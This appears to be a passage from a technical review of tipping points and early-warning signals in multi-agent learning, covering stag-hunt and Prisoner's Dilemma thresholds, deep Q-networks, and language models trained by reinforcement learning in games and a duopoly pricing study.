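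Slowing down can also locate the threshold before any pair has tipped. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) uses the standard result that the recovery rate (1 divided by the return time) shrinks as the square root of the distance to the bifurcation. The square of the rate therefore falls almost linearly, reaching zero at the threshold. In the stag hunt, a line through the squared rates at T = 0.30 and T = 0.31 reaches zero at T = 0.322.

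In a simulation, the experimenter can measure recovery directly by copying a settled run, nudging the estimates in the copy, and continuing both runs with the same random numbers. Inferring the return time from natural fluctuations takes far more data. To keep the error to about 10 per cent, the record must be about 200 times as long as the return time, or 190,000 updates at T = 0.32. *No warning for slow transitions*, by van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer, makes the general point that the length of record needed for a warning depends on how fast the system responds.

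The choice of what to record matters just as much. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that stable fluctuations in other directions can hide the signal until the system is very close to tipping. In the stag hunt, the signal is in the average of the two hunters' estimates. A disturbance that pushes their estimates apart fades in about 53 updates at T = 0.32, faster than at low temperatures. Recording choices instead of estimates also weakens the signal. With batches of 1,000, the randomness of the choices would cut the correlation at T = 0.32 from 0.90 to about 0.14.

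### Why noise makes the jump come early

Close to the critical temperature, the edge of the basin is near the cooperative rest point and the pull back toward that point is weak, so random fluctuations can end cooperation before the temperature reaches its critical value. *Tipping points near a delayed saddle node bifurcation with periodic forcing* (2014) gives the example of a simple equation with noise, whose solution had a 25 to 43 per cent chance of having already escaped as the parameter approached its critical value.

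*The Price of Paranoia* (2026) points out that stag hunters get the least information where they need it most. When the partner cooperates two-thirds of the time, the two actions have the same average payoff, but the payoff from hunting the stag still has a standard deviation of about 1.9. The paper also gives a formula for the collapse, but in that formula cooperation only approaches the boundary from above, so noise has to push it across.

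Kramers' formula, from physics, estimates how long noise takes to push a system out of a basin of attraction. For cooperating hunters, it gives roughly the following waiting times, measured in updates.

| T | α = 0.1, batches of 100 | α = 0.01, batches of 100 | α = 0.01, batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | about a million | practically never | practically never |
| 0.31 | about 6,000 | practically never | practically never |
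| 0.32 | a few hundred | about 20,000 | over a billion |

A collapse at 0.31 in the noisiest setting would therefore not refute the forecast. The distance between the observed collapse and 0.321 should shrink roughly as (α/K)^(2/3), so making α/K ten times smaller should make the distance about 4.6 times smaller. One can check the forecast by plotting the observed collapse temperatures against (α/K)^(2/3) and extending the line to zero noise. If the line's value there is well away from 0.321, the forecast is wrong.

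### How a test can mislead

A simulation run may end while the learners are still in a metastable phase. Goll and colleagues' Q-learners cooperated for two million steps before cooperation broke down. In Zhao and colleagues' grid of learners, near the critical temptation, cooperation fell almost to zero and then took over after about 100,000 steps. Runs may be too short if the estimated value of a neglected action is still drifting, or if the result changes with the starting estimates. Varying those estimates and making some runs ten times longer helps address this problem.

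Averaging over seeds can hide two different outcomes. At T = 0.32, with α = 0.01 and batches of 100, about 63 per cent of pairs would collapse within 20,000 updates. The average rate of cooperation would be about 33 per cent, although hardly any pair would cooperate at that rate. A histogram of individual runs would show two peaks. Zhao and colleagues plotted such a histogram and found that runs moved from the high peak to the low one as the temptation to defect rose. If the histogram pools policies from all times and seeds, as Rudd-Jones and colleagues' does, the experimenter also has to look at single runs to see whether they stay at one peak or switch.

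A steep but smooth change, such as the drop in cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as T falls, is easy to mistake for a bifurcation. If the change is smooth, the upward and downward sweeps agree, all seeds give about the same result, and smaller steps in T produce smaller changes in cooperation. Slowing down does not distinguish the two, because it is not specific to tipping points (Kefi 2013). In the stag hunt where two hare hunters earn 1 each, for example, the return time becomes infinite at T = 0.5, yet cooperation changes continuously.

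The theory may also contain a constant that someone chose after seeing the simulations. A sign of this is a constant with no counterpart in the algorithm, such as the softmax sensitivity in Zhao and colleagues' theory. The remedy is to fix every constant before predicting a new case. The forecast of 0.577 for the more valuable stag is meant as such a test, since it leaves nothing to adjust.

### Abrupt or gradual?

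*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models agents who gain from radical behaviour and an institution that punishes them using out-of-date information. The paper derives a critical delay at which stable behaviour should give way to oscillation, and it states hypotheses before describing the simulations. Itkin simulated 240 agents on a network, with 50 seeds per setting, and counted a run as "runaway" if the radical share exceeded 40 per cent at any point in the second half of the run.

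Among Q-learners, the share of runaway runs rose gradually, from 10 per cent without delay to 72 per cent at a delay of 30 steps. The change was much more abrupt among agents that followed a fixed threshold rule without learning. At a delay of two steps, 90 per cent of their runs were stable, but at three steps, 62 per cent were runaway. For both kinds of agent, longer delays led to more runaway runs, as the theory predicts. But the simulation's steps do not correspond to the equation's units of time, so the experiment could not test the predicted value of the critical delay. The size of the effect also depends on the cut-off. At a delay of 20 steps, raising the cut-off from 30 to 50 per cent reduced the runaway share for the rule-following agents from 100 to 64 per cent.

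A gradual change can still be a bifurcation. When the players in Lovett and Fu's game first separate, the distance between their positions grows continuously from zero, so a test that detects only jumps would miss the threshold.

For populations, physicists use finite-size scaling, repeating the sweep at several population sizes and extrapolating to an infinite one. If the transition is abrupt, the histogram near the threshold keeps two separate peaks as the population grows, and intermediate outcomes become rarer. If it is gradual, the peaks merge or there is only ever one. For hunters who choose independently, the early collapse should also move toward its limit, with the remaining distance shrinking roughly as the population size to the power −2/3. That limit may differ slightly from 0.321 unless α/K is also small, because noise keeps individual hunters' estimates spread out however many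 hunters there are. *Indirect tipping* (2026) compared populations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 language-model agents in this way, measuring how large a committed minority had to be to overturn a convention. As the population grew, the outcomes became more predictable and the critical minority size approached the mean-field value.

### Early-warning signals tried so far

Little research exists on early warnings in learning agents. The 2021 single-agent study found that an agent with a short memory took distinctly longer to learn a navigation task near the settings where its final reward rose sharply. An agent without memory did not slow down in this way. These results came from the noise-free equation, so they do not show whether an observer could detect the slowdown in a real training run.

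Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in a group, described in *Human Values Matter*. They simulated communities of GPT-4o agents that work, share and fight over resources, and that die out if resources run short. In some communities, prompts told about half the agents to disregard a particular value. The researchers then estimated the safety margin, the distance between the stable population and the level below which it collapses, and compared it with the correlation between population sizes on successive days.

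| Community | Safety margin, in agents | Day-to-day correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Without tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |
| Unmodified | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Without power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Without benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |

The order matches what critical slowing down predicts, but both columns come from the same simulations, and nobody monitored a community for warning signs as it moved toward collapse. The correlations may also reflect something other than recovery from disturbances. If a correlation of 0.958 decayed exponentially, it would still be about 0.68 after nine days, but in the communities without tradition it had turned negative by about then. The communities started with 3 to 33 agents, so growth toward the stable level could explain part of the pattern. These agents did not update their weights either, so the result concerns a population of fixed models.

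Detecting an approaching tipping point in a large population of learners may not require a long record. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) lets a simulated network settle at each parameter value, then computes warning signals from the differences between nodes in a single snapshot. The same method could be applied to a thousand simulated stag hunters, whose estimates an experimenter can read directly. Outside simulations, warning signals can be too weak to use, as *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found for honey bee colony collapse.

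## Do the predictions hold for deep networks and language models?

It is too early to tell. In the studies of deep learners discussed here, nobody calculated a critical parameter value and then found it by training the agents. Results from several experiments match the theory on which outcomes a game allows. They provide much less evidence about the parameter values at which one outcome gives way to another, and deep learning changes the learning process in ways that could shift those values.

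### What the equations leave out

In the learning equations, an agent keeps a separate estimate or probability for each action in each state. A deep Q-network computes the estimates for all states from one shared set of parameters, so learning in one state also changes the policy in others.

Sharing parameters across states can change the discount factor γ needed for cooperation. In the two-state Prisoner's Dilemma with b1 = 3, b2 = 1.5 and c = 1, agents can sustain cooperation in the good state alone when γ is above 0.333. A network that always produced the same policy in both states could sustain cooperation only by cooperating in both, which requires γ above 0.667. Real networks usually separate states better than this, but how well depends on their architecture and inputs.

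Deep Q-learners also train on old data, which they sample at random from a replay buffer of past steps. Suppose two softmax learners play matching pennies for payoffs of 1 and −1, with T = 0.5 and α = 0.01. According to the Q-learning equation, they spiral into the equilibrium. If each agent instead moves its estimates toward the average rewards in a buffer, it responds to its opponent's past play, and this delay can keep both agents circling. Linearising the equation around the equilibrium shows that they keep circling once the buffer holds more than about 70 rounds. The buffers in the experiments below hold 100,000 steps or more.

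The same delay affects the forecast less in the stag hunt. With γ = 0, the critical temperature stays at 0.321, although the hunters take longer to tip. A forecast of collapse in one game can therefore survive a replay buffer that invalidates a forecast of convergence in another.

Another addition is the target network, a slowly updated copy that supplies the estimates of future value. In Yamaguchi's experiments, each update closes only 0.1 per cent of the gap between the copy and the network being trained, so the copy lags by about 1,000 updates. Lagging estimates made Goll and colleagues' Q-learners oscillate at high discount factors.

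Adaptive optimisers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so learning speed varies during training and can differ between agents. A pair of agents that starts near the edge of a basin of attraction can therefore reach a different outcome, even if the rest points have not moved.

### Patience can favour defection

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) is an early study of how such settings affect cooperation. The researchers trained pairs of independent deep Q-learners on two grid games. In Gathering, players collect apples that grow back after a while, and they can fire a beam that removes the other player for some time after two hits. Firing earns nothing directly, so the researchers treated frequent firing as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if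 both are close by when one catches it. Hunting alone counts as defection.

| Change in the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More defection | More defection |
| Larger replay buffer | Less defection | Less defection |
| Larger network | More defection | Less defection |

In the two-state Prisoner's Dilemma, a higher discount factor γ makes cooperation possible. In Gathering, it favoured defection instead, probably because removing a rival takes time now and brings more apples later. When apples grew back very quickly, even patient agents had no reason to fire. Leibo and colleagues offer no such explanation for Wolfpack, where waiting for a partner would seem to reward patience too. Forecasting the effect of γ requires knowing whether cooperation or defection brings its reward later.

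The effect of network size depends on which behaviour is harder to learn. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. In both games, the larger network produced more of the harder behaviour.

A payoff table does not show how network size will affect cooperation. Leibo and colleagues estimated a table for each game by playing cooperative and defecting policies against each other. When Gathering was a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma, as were some versions of Wolfpack. A forecast based only on the payoff table would therefore be the same for both games, but a larger network had opposite effects in them.

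The replay buffers held 100,000 or 1,000,000 steps, equivalent to 100 or 1,000 full episodes. Leibo and colleagues suggest that more experience of the other agent made it easier to dodge the beam in Gathering and to coordinate in Wolfpack. The slower response to the other agent's current policy could also have contributed. The researchers reported trends across a few settings and did not look for critical values.

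### Deep Q-networks in matrix games

Rudd-Jones and colleagues chose games closer to those the theory describes. They trained two independent deep Q-networks on the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies, a stag hunt and Chicken, in which each player wants to be aggressive only if the other gives way. They also trained three agents on Simple Spread, in which the agents must cover different landmarks without colliding. The four matrix games have only one state, so sharing parameters across states cannot affect the result. Any departure from the equations must come from other parts of the algorithm, such as the replay buffer or the target network.

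They applied four diagnostics to the agents' parameters after the burn-in:

- The stationary distribution shows where the parameters spend their time. The size of its covariance matrix measures how widely they vary.
- The largest Lyapunov exponent tests for chaos.
- A recurrence plot marks every pair of times at which the parameters were nearly the same. Evenly spaced diagonal lines indicate a cycle.
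- The correlation dimension is about 0 for a fixed point and 1 for a cycle. A fractional value above 1 is a sign of chaos.

The table gives the three numerical results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals over eight seeds.

| Game | Size of covariance | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.102 ± 0.041 | about 0 | 0.438 ± 0.042 |
| Matching pennies | 2.351 ± 0.103 | 0.039 ± 0.002 | 1.154 ± 0.075 |
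| Stag hunt | 0.553 ± 0.068 | about 0 | 0.628 ± 0.050 |
| Chicken | 0.118 ± 0.022 | about 0 | 0.760 ± 0.034 |
| Simple Spread | 0.956 ± 0.015 | about 0 | 0.441 ± 0.064 |

With softmax exploration, the deep learners mostly ended up where the replicator equation predicts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled near mutual defection, going by the payoffs. The paper's payoff table seems to have its action labels swapped, because the action marked "C" earns more whatever the other player does, but two players who both choose it get 1 each instead of 3.

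However, some starting points led to outcomes that the equation does not predict. In matching pennies, the deep learners' cycles grew, whereas the replicator equation gives closed loops and the Q-learning equation gives an inward spiral. In Chicken, the deep learners drifted toward defection. Rudd-Jones and colleagues attribute these departures to the extra randomness from the network, the gradient updates and the target network. The delay from a replay buffer could also explain the growing cycles.

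With ε-greedy exploration, the learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma settled at one of two fixed points. They may have defected at both, because the plotted parameters are not action probabilities in this case, and an ε-greedy agent behaves the same way under different estimates if they are in the same order.

The diagnostics are hard to interpret. The paper defines a positive exponent as evidence of chaos, but it treats the one in matching pennies as a sign of cycling. This caution is sensible because random updates can produce a positive exponent even if the underlying motion is regular. The method finds two moments when the parameters were nearly equal and measures how quickly the trajectories from those moments separate, and random updates push them apart. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Simple Spread have almost the same exponent and dimension, yet the paper describes the first as a fixed point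 and the second as a noisy cycle. These numbers would therefore be a weak basis for locating a bifurcation.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues also varied γ and the final exploration rate in matching pennies. Cycling weakened as γ approached 1. The learners reached a fixed point when the final exploration rate was zero. A small final rate produced cycles, and a larger one made them less distinct.

The result for γ need not contradict Geng and colleagues' finding that tabular actor-critic learners become chaotic at γ = 0.95 in a two-state version of matching pennies. In that game, γ links learning in the two states, whereas in a single-state game it can matter only through imperfections in learning, such as uneven updates or a lagging target network. Neither result shows what a deep learner would do in a game with several states, where both effects would be present.

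Rudd-Jones and colleagues say that their paper does not yet provide "formal predictive guarantees" linking the design of an algorithm to its long-run behaviour. Their stag hunt would still suit a test. Each player gets 4 if both hunt stag, 3 if both hunt hare and 0 if they choose differently. Hunting stag is therefore better whenever the partner does so more than 3/7 of the time, which makes it the risk-dominant choice. The hare convention should disappear at T ≈ 1.15, by the same tangency calculation as before. They did not vary the temperature, so they could not have seen this.

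### A phase map that a smooth decline would also produce

Yamaguchi's grid experiments look more like a search for thresholds, although no agent gains by defecting. The study covers 19 combinations of grid size and agent density, with 50 seeds each. It scores each combination by the share of test episodes in which every agent reaches the goal, and by a stability index that is high when the prediction errors during training vary little.

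The map's reference point is the 60th percentile of both scores. Combinations within about 0.4 of that point form the "fragile" region. Those further away count as coordinated if their scores are high and jammed if the agents mostly fail.

This procedure can find three regimes even when there is no abrupt transition. If both scores fell in equal steps from 1 to 0 across the 19 combinations, the 60th percentile of each would be 0.6. The rule would then classify 3 combinations as coordinated, 10 as fragile and 6 as jammed.

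The success score also falls steeply as agents are added for a reason unrelated to coordination, since one agent's failure makes the whole episode count as a failure. If each agent independently reached the goal 99 per cent of the time, all of them would arrive in 98 per cent of episodes with 2 agents, 72 per cent with 32 and 8 per cent with 256. Larger grids are at a further disadvantage because the step limit grows more slowly than the number of cells. The smallest grid has 64 cells and allows 64 steps per episode, while the largest has 1,024 cells and allows 256 steps.

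The training curves provide better evidence for a distinct middle regime. On a grid 24 cells wide with few agents, the agents repeatedly began to arrive together and then stopped. On a smaller grid, coordination improved steadily. A smooth decline in the final scores would not by itself explain these reversals. But a run that alternates like this could be cycling, switching between two outcomes, or responding to noise near a single outcome, and the averages in the phase map are not enough to tell which.

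Yamaguchi attributes the three regimes to each agent's environment shifting as the other agents learn. To test this, Yamaguchi removed the identity number from each agent's input. The success rate then hardly varied with density, and the three regimes disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between the agents cause the shifting, which in turn causes the regimes.

Removing the numbers did change the result. But agents without them still share a policy that changes during training, so each agent's environment still shifts. The analysis doesn't count this shift because it measures only how much an agent differs from the average agent, which is zero when all agents are alike. Removing the numbers also made the gradients several times larger, so the differences between agents were not the only thing that changed. The study ran this test only on the two smaller grids, not on the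 larger ones where the alternation was clearest.

### Language models that learn by playing each other

A language model often starts with a habit of cooperating from its earlier training, but reinforcement learning can remove it. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of policy gradient that runs several games from the same starting conditions and makes the moves from the better-scoring games more likely.

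One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, and with neutral letters in place of the action names. All the models began with average rewards above the level of mutual defection and then fell to it. The models also ended up playing greedily in two games about dividing items. The Qwen models briefly earned more than the greedy level before falling to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to it. In one of these games, the players exchange messages before splitting ten coins, which are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. The models learned to report their coin values honestly and then demand all ten coins. They each earned 27.5 per round, compared with almost 50 for models trained to maximise the joint reward.

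This result agrees with the theory but does not test a threshold. The models used γ = 0.9, and grim trigger is stable in this Prisoner's Dilemma when γ is above 1/2. Permanent defection is also stable at every γ, so the equations allow both outcomes. Testing the threshold would require starting with models that already play grim trigger and gradually lowering γ.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) made a broader comparison in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They trained pairs of small Gemma models on repeated two-action games using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), another policy-gradient method.

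| Game | What the pairs learned |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Mutual defection in every run |
| Matching pennies | Policies that hovered around the mixed equilibrium |
| Chicken | One player gave way and the other did not; which one varied between runs |
| Stag hunt | Both hunted hares in 90 per cent of runs |

These are the kinds of outcome we would expect from the payoff tables. In the stag hunt, the average reward of 1.30 combines nine pairs that earned about 1 with one pair that earned about 4, so it doesn't describe any single run. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) also reports that fine-tuned players in a Prisoner's Dilemma moved closer to the Nash equilibrium.

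Garcia Segura and colleagues could also set a model's initial probability of cooperating to about 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 by choosing different words for the two actions. The same technique could locate the edge of a basin in the stag hunt, but they used it to study agents that learn to influence how their partner learns. In the stag hunt, an independent learner paired with such an agent reached mutual cooperation in every run. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and earned only 0.10 per round. Forecasts for independent learners do not cover such pairs, even though one of the two agents is an independent learner.

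Piche and colleagues come closest to bracketing a threshold with a parameter sweep. They added a term of strength β to the training rule that favours actions that help the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that harm the partner when the agent has done worse. At β = 0, all runs ended in greedy play. They then tried 0.5, 1 and 2, and kept the smallest value that reliably prevented it. That value was 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in the game without messages and 2 in the game with messages. The threshold for reliably preventing greedy play therefore lies between 0 and 0.5 in the first game, between 0.5 and 1 in the second and between 1 and 2 in the third.

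Nobody derived these values in advance, and they are not comparable across games. The added term multiplies two advantages, so its strength relative to the ordinary update also depends on how the experimenters scale the rewards.

Even with the chosen values of β, about two of the eight runs in some games still ended in greedy play. In those runs, the probabilities used to generate text had come to differ from those used in training. This corrupted the updates, and the models began to break the required format. In deep systems, a histogram with two peaks can therefore result from a numerical failure rather than from two basins of attraction.

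### Discounting in a pricing game

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models with GRPO to set prices in a market with two firms. Models that competed against copies of themselves ended near the competitive price whether the discount factor γ was 0 or 0.9. But against a fixed rival that copied the model's last price, a model with 600 million parameters reached 0.02 at γ = 0 and 1.01 at γ = 0.9, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

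The theory predicts a gradual change between the two values of γ, although the results look like a threshold. A lower price wins customers now but leads the rival to lower its price later. As γ rises, the rival's response matters more, so the best steady price rises smoothly. With this game's demand function, that price is about 0.5 on the same scale at γ = 0.5 and 0.92 at γ = 0.9. Two values of γ are too few to show whether the models' prices follow this curve or jump.

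The result also depends on the model. A version with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.85 during training at γ = 0.9. When Tran and Yu paired it with a copy of itself for longer games, each firm kept slightly undercutting the other's last price until both prices were below the competitive level.

Models can charge similarly high prices while following different strategies. Tran and Yu trained some models against the rival that copied prices and others against one that sometimes undercut them. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds of model typically charged twice their cost. The researchers then cloned the running market and forced one firm to cut its price by 10 per cent. Models trained against the copying rival ignored the cut, so it was profitable. With models trained against the undercutting rival, the other firm could match the cut in full, and the cut lost money in four of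 nine runs.

This matters for a forecast because the thresholds for γ apply to particular strategies. A discount factor that makes retaliation an effective deterrent will not deter defection if neither firm retaliates. Before calculating a threshold for a group of cooperating models, a forecaster has to find out how they respond to defection, which does not occur in their normal play.

### Strategies that training never samples

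The model could also make the undercutting rival stop for ten periods by answering with a very low price. This price war was costly at first but would have paid for itself early in an episode. Under a policy-gradient equation, the probability of starting one would therefore grow, however small it was at the start.

In each of nine runs, the language models tried the price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 answers, and they never learned it. Tabular Q-learners, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience. With the same amount of experience as the language models, they learned it in only one of 50 runs.

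Tran and Yu then replaced one answer in ten with a price war and updated the models as if they had chosen it. All four runs of the smallest model learned to start price wars on their own. The incentive had existed before, but the models had sampled too few price wars to learn from it. Under the learning equation, an action with a probability of one in a million can still become more likely, but a training run with 40,000 answers will usually never sample it.

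GRPO makes this problem worse because it learns only from differences within a group of games. When every game in the group earns the same reward, the update is zero. In one self-play experiment, all the games in each group had the same prices from the 39th round of training onward, so learning stopped. Changing γ then would have had no effect. An experimenter who lowered γ to find where cooperation collapses might see cooperation survive at every value and wrongly conclude that it was stable.

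### Is there a temperature for language models?

In language-model training, the nearest counterparts to T in the Q-learning equation are the entropy bonus and the KL penalty, which penalises a model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model. Both are only analogies, because the equations describe choices between a few actions, whereas these terms act on tokens. A language model's sampling temperature is a poor counterpart to T. In the actor-critic equation, the softmax temperature affects only the speed of learning, and the entropy bonus η determines the rest points.

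Training can remove nearly all randomness from a model's output, a problem called entropy collapse. This resembles learning at a temperature close to zero, where agents rarely try anything new. An entropy bonus counteracts the collapse, but the randomness it adds is not always useful. In the stag hunt, a very large bonus makes each hunter choose evenly between stag and hare. In a language model, the bonus can spread probability over many thousands of tokens, most of which are not valid moves.

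When Tran and Yu increased the entropy bonus fivefold, the share of price wars in the model's answers rose from 0.6 to 1.9 per cent, but the model did not adopt them. Its output became steadily more random, and after about 140 rounds of training its answers could no longer be read as prices. Piche and colleagues report a similar breakdown in an Olmo model, whose entropy rose sharply after about 400 training steps. A sudden loss of cooperation in a sweep over the bonus could therefore occur because the model can no longer play the game.

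The KL penalty differs from temperature in another way, because it pulls the policy toward the reference model instead of toward an even split. Suppose that the penalty acts directly on a stag hunter's two actions with strength λ, and that the reference model hunts the stag with probability x₀. For two identical hunters with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, the rest-point equation becomes

3x − 2 = λ [ ln(x/(1 − x)) − ln(x₀/(1 − x₀)) ]

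If x₀ is 1/2, this is the earlier equation with λ in place of T, and cooperation disappears at λ = 0.321. If x₀ is 0.9, cooperation is stable at every λ, and the defecting convention disappears at λ ≈ 0.39. In that case, raising the penalty would protect cooperation, unlike raising the temperature, which destroys it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the penalty creates no tipping point. With the same cooperative reference model, the cooperation rate falls smoothly from 64 per cent at λ = 1 to about 0.04 per cent at λ = 0.1. Piche and colleagues used no KL penalty in their Prisoner's Dilemma and a coefficient of only 0.001 in the other two games. If the analogy holds even roughly, 0.001 was far too small to preserve the models' original tendency to cooperate.
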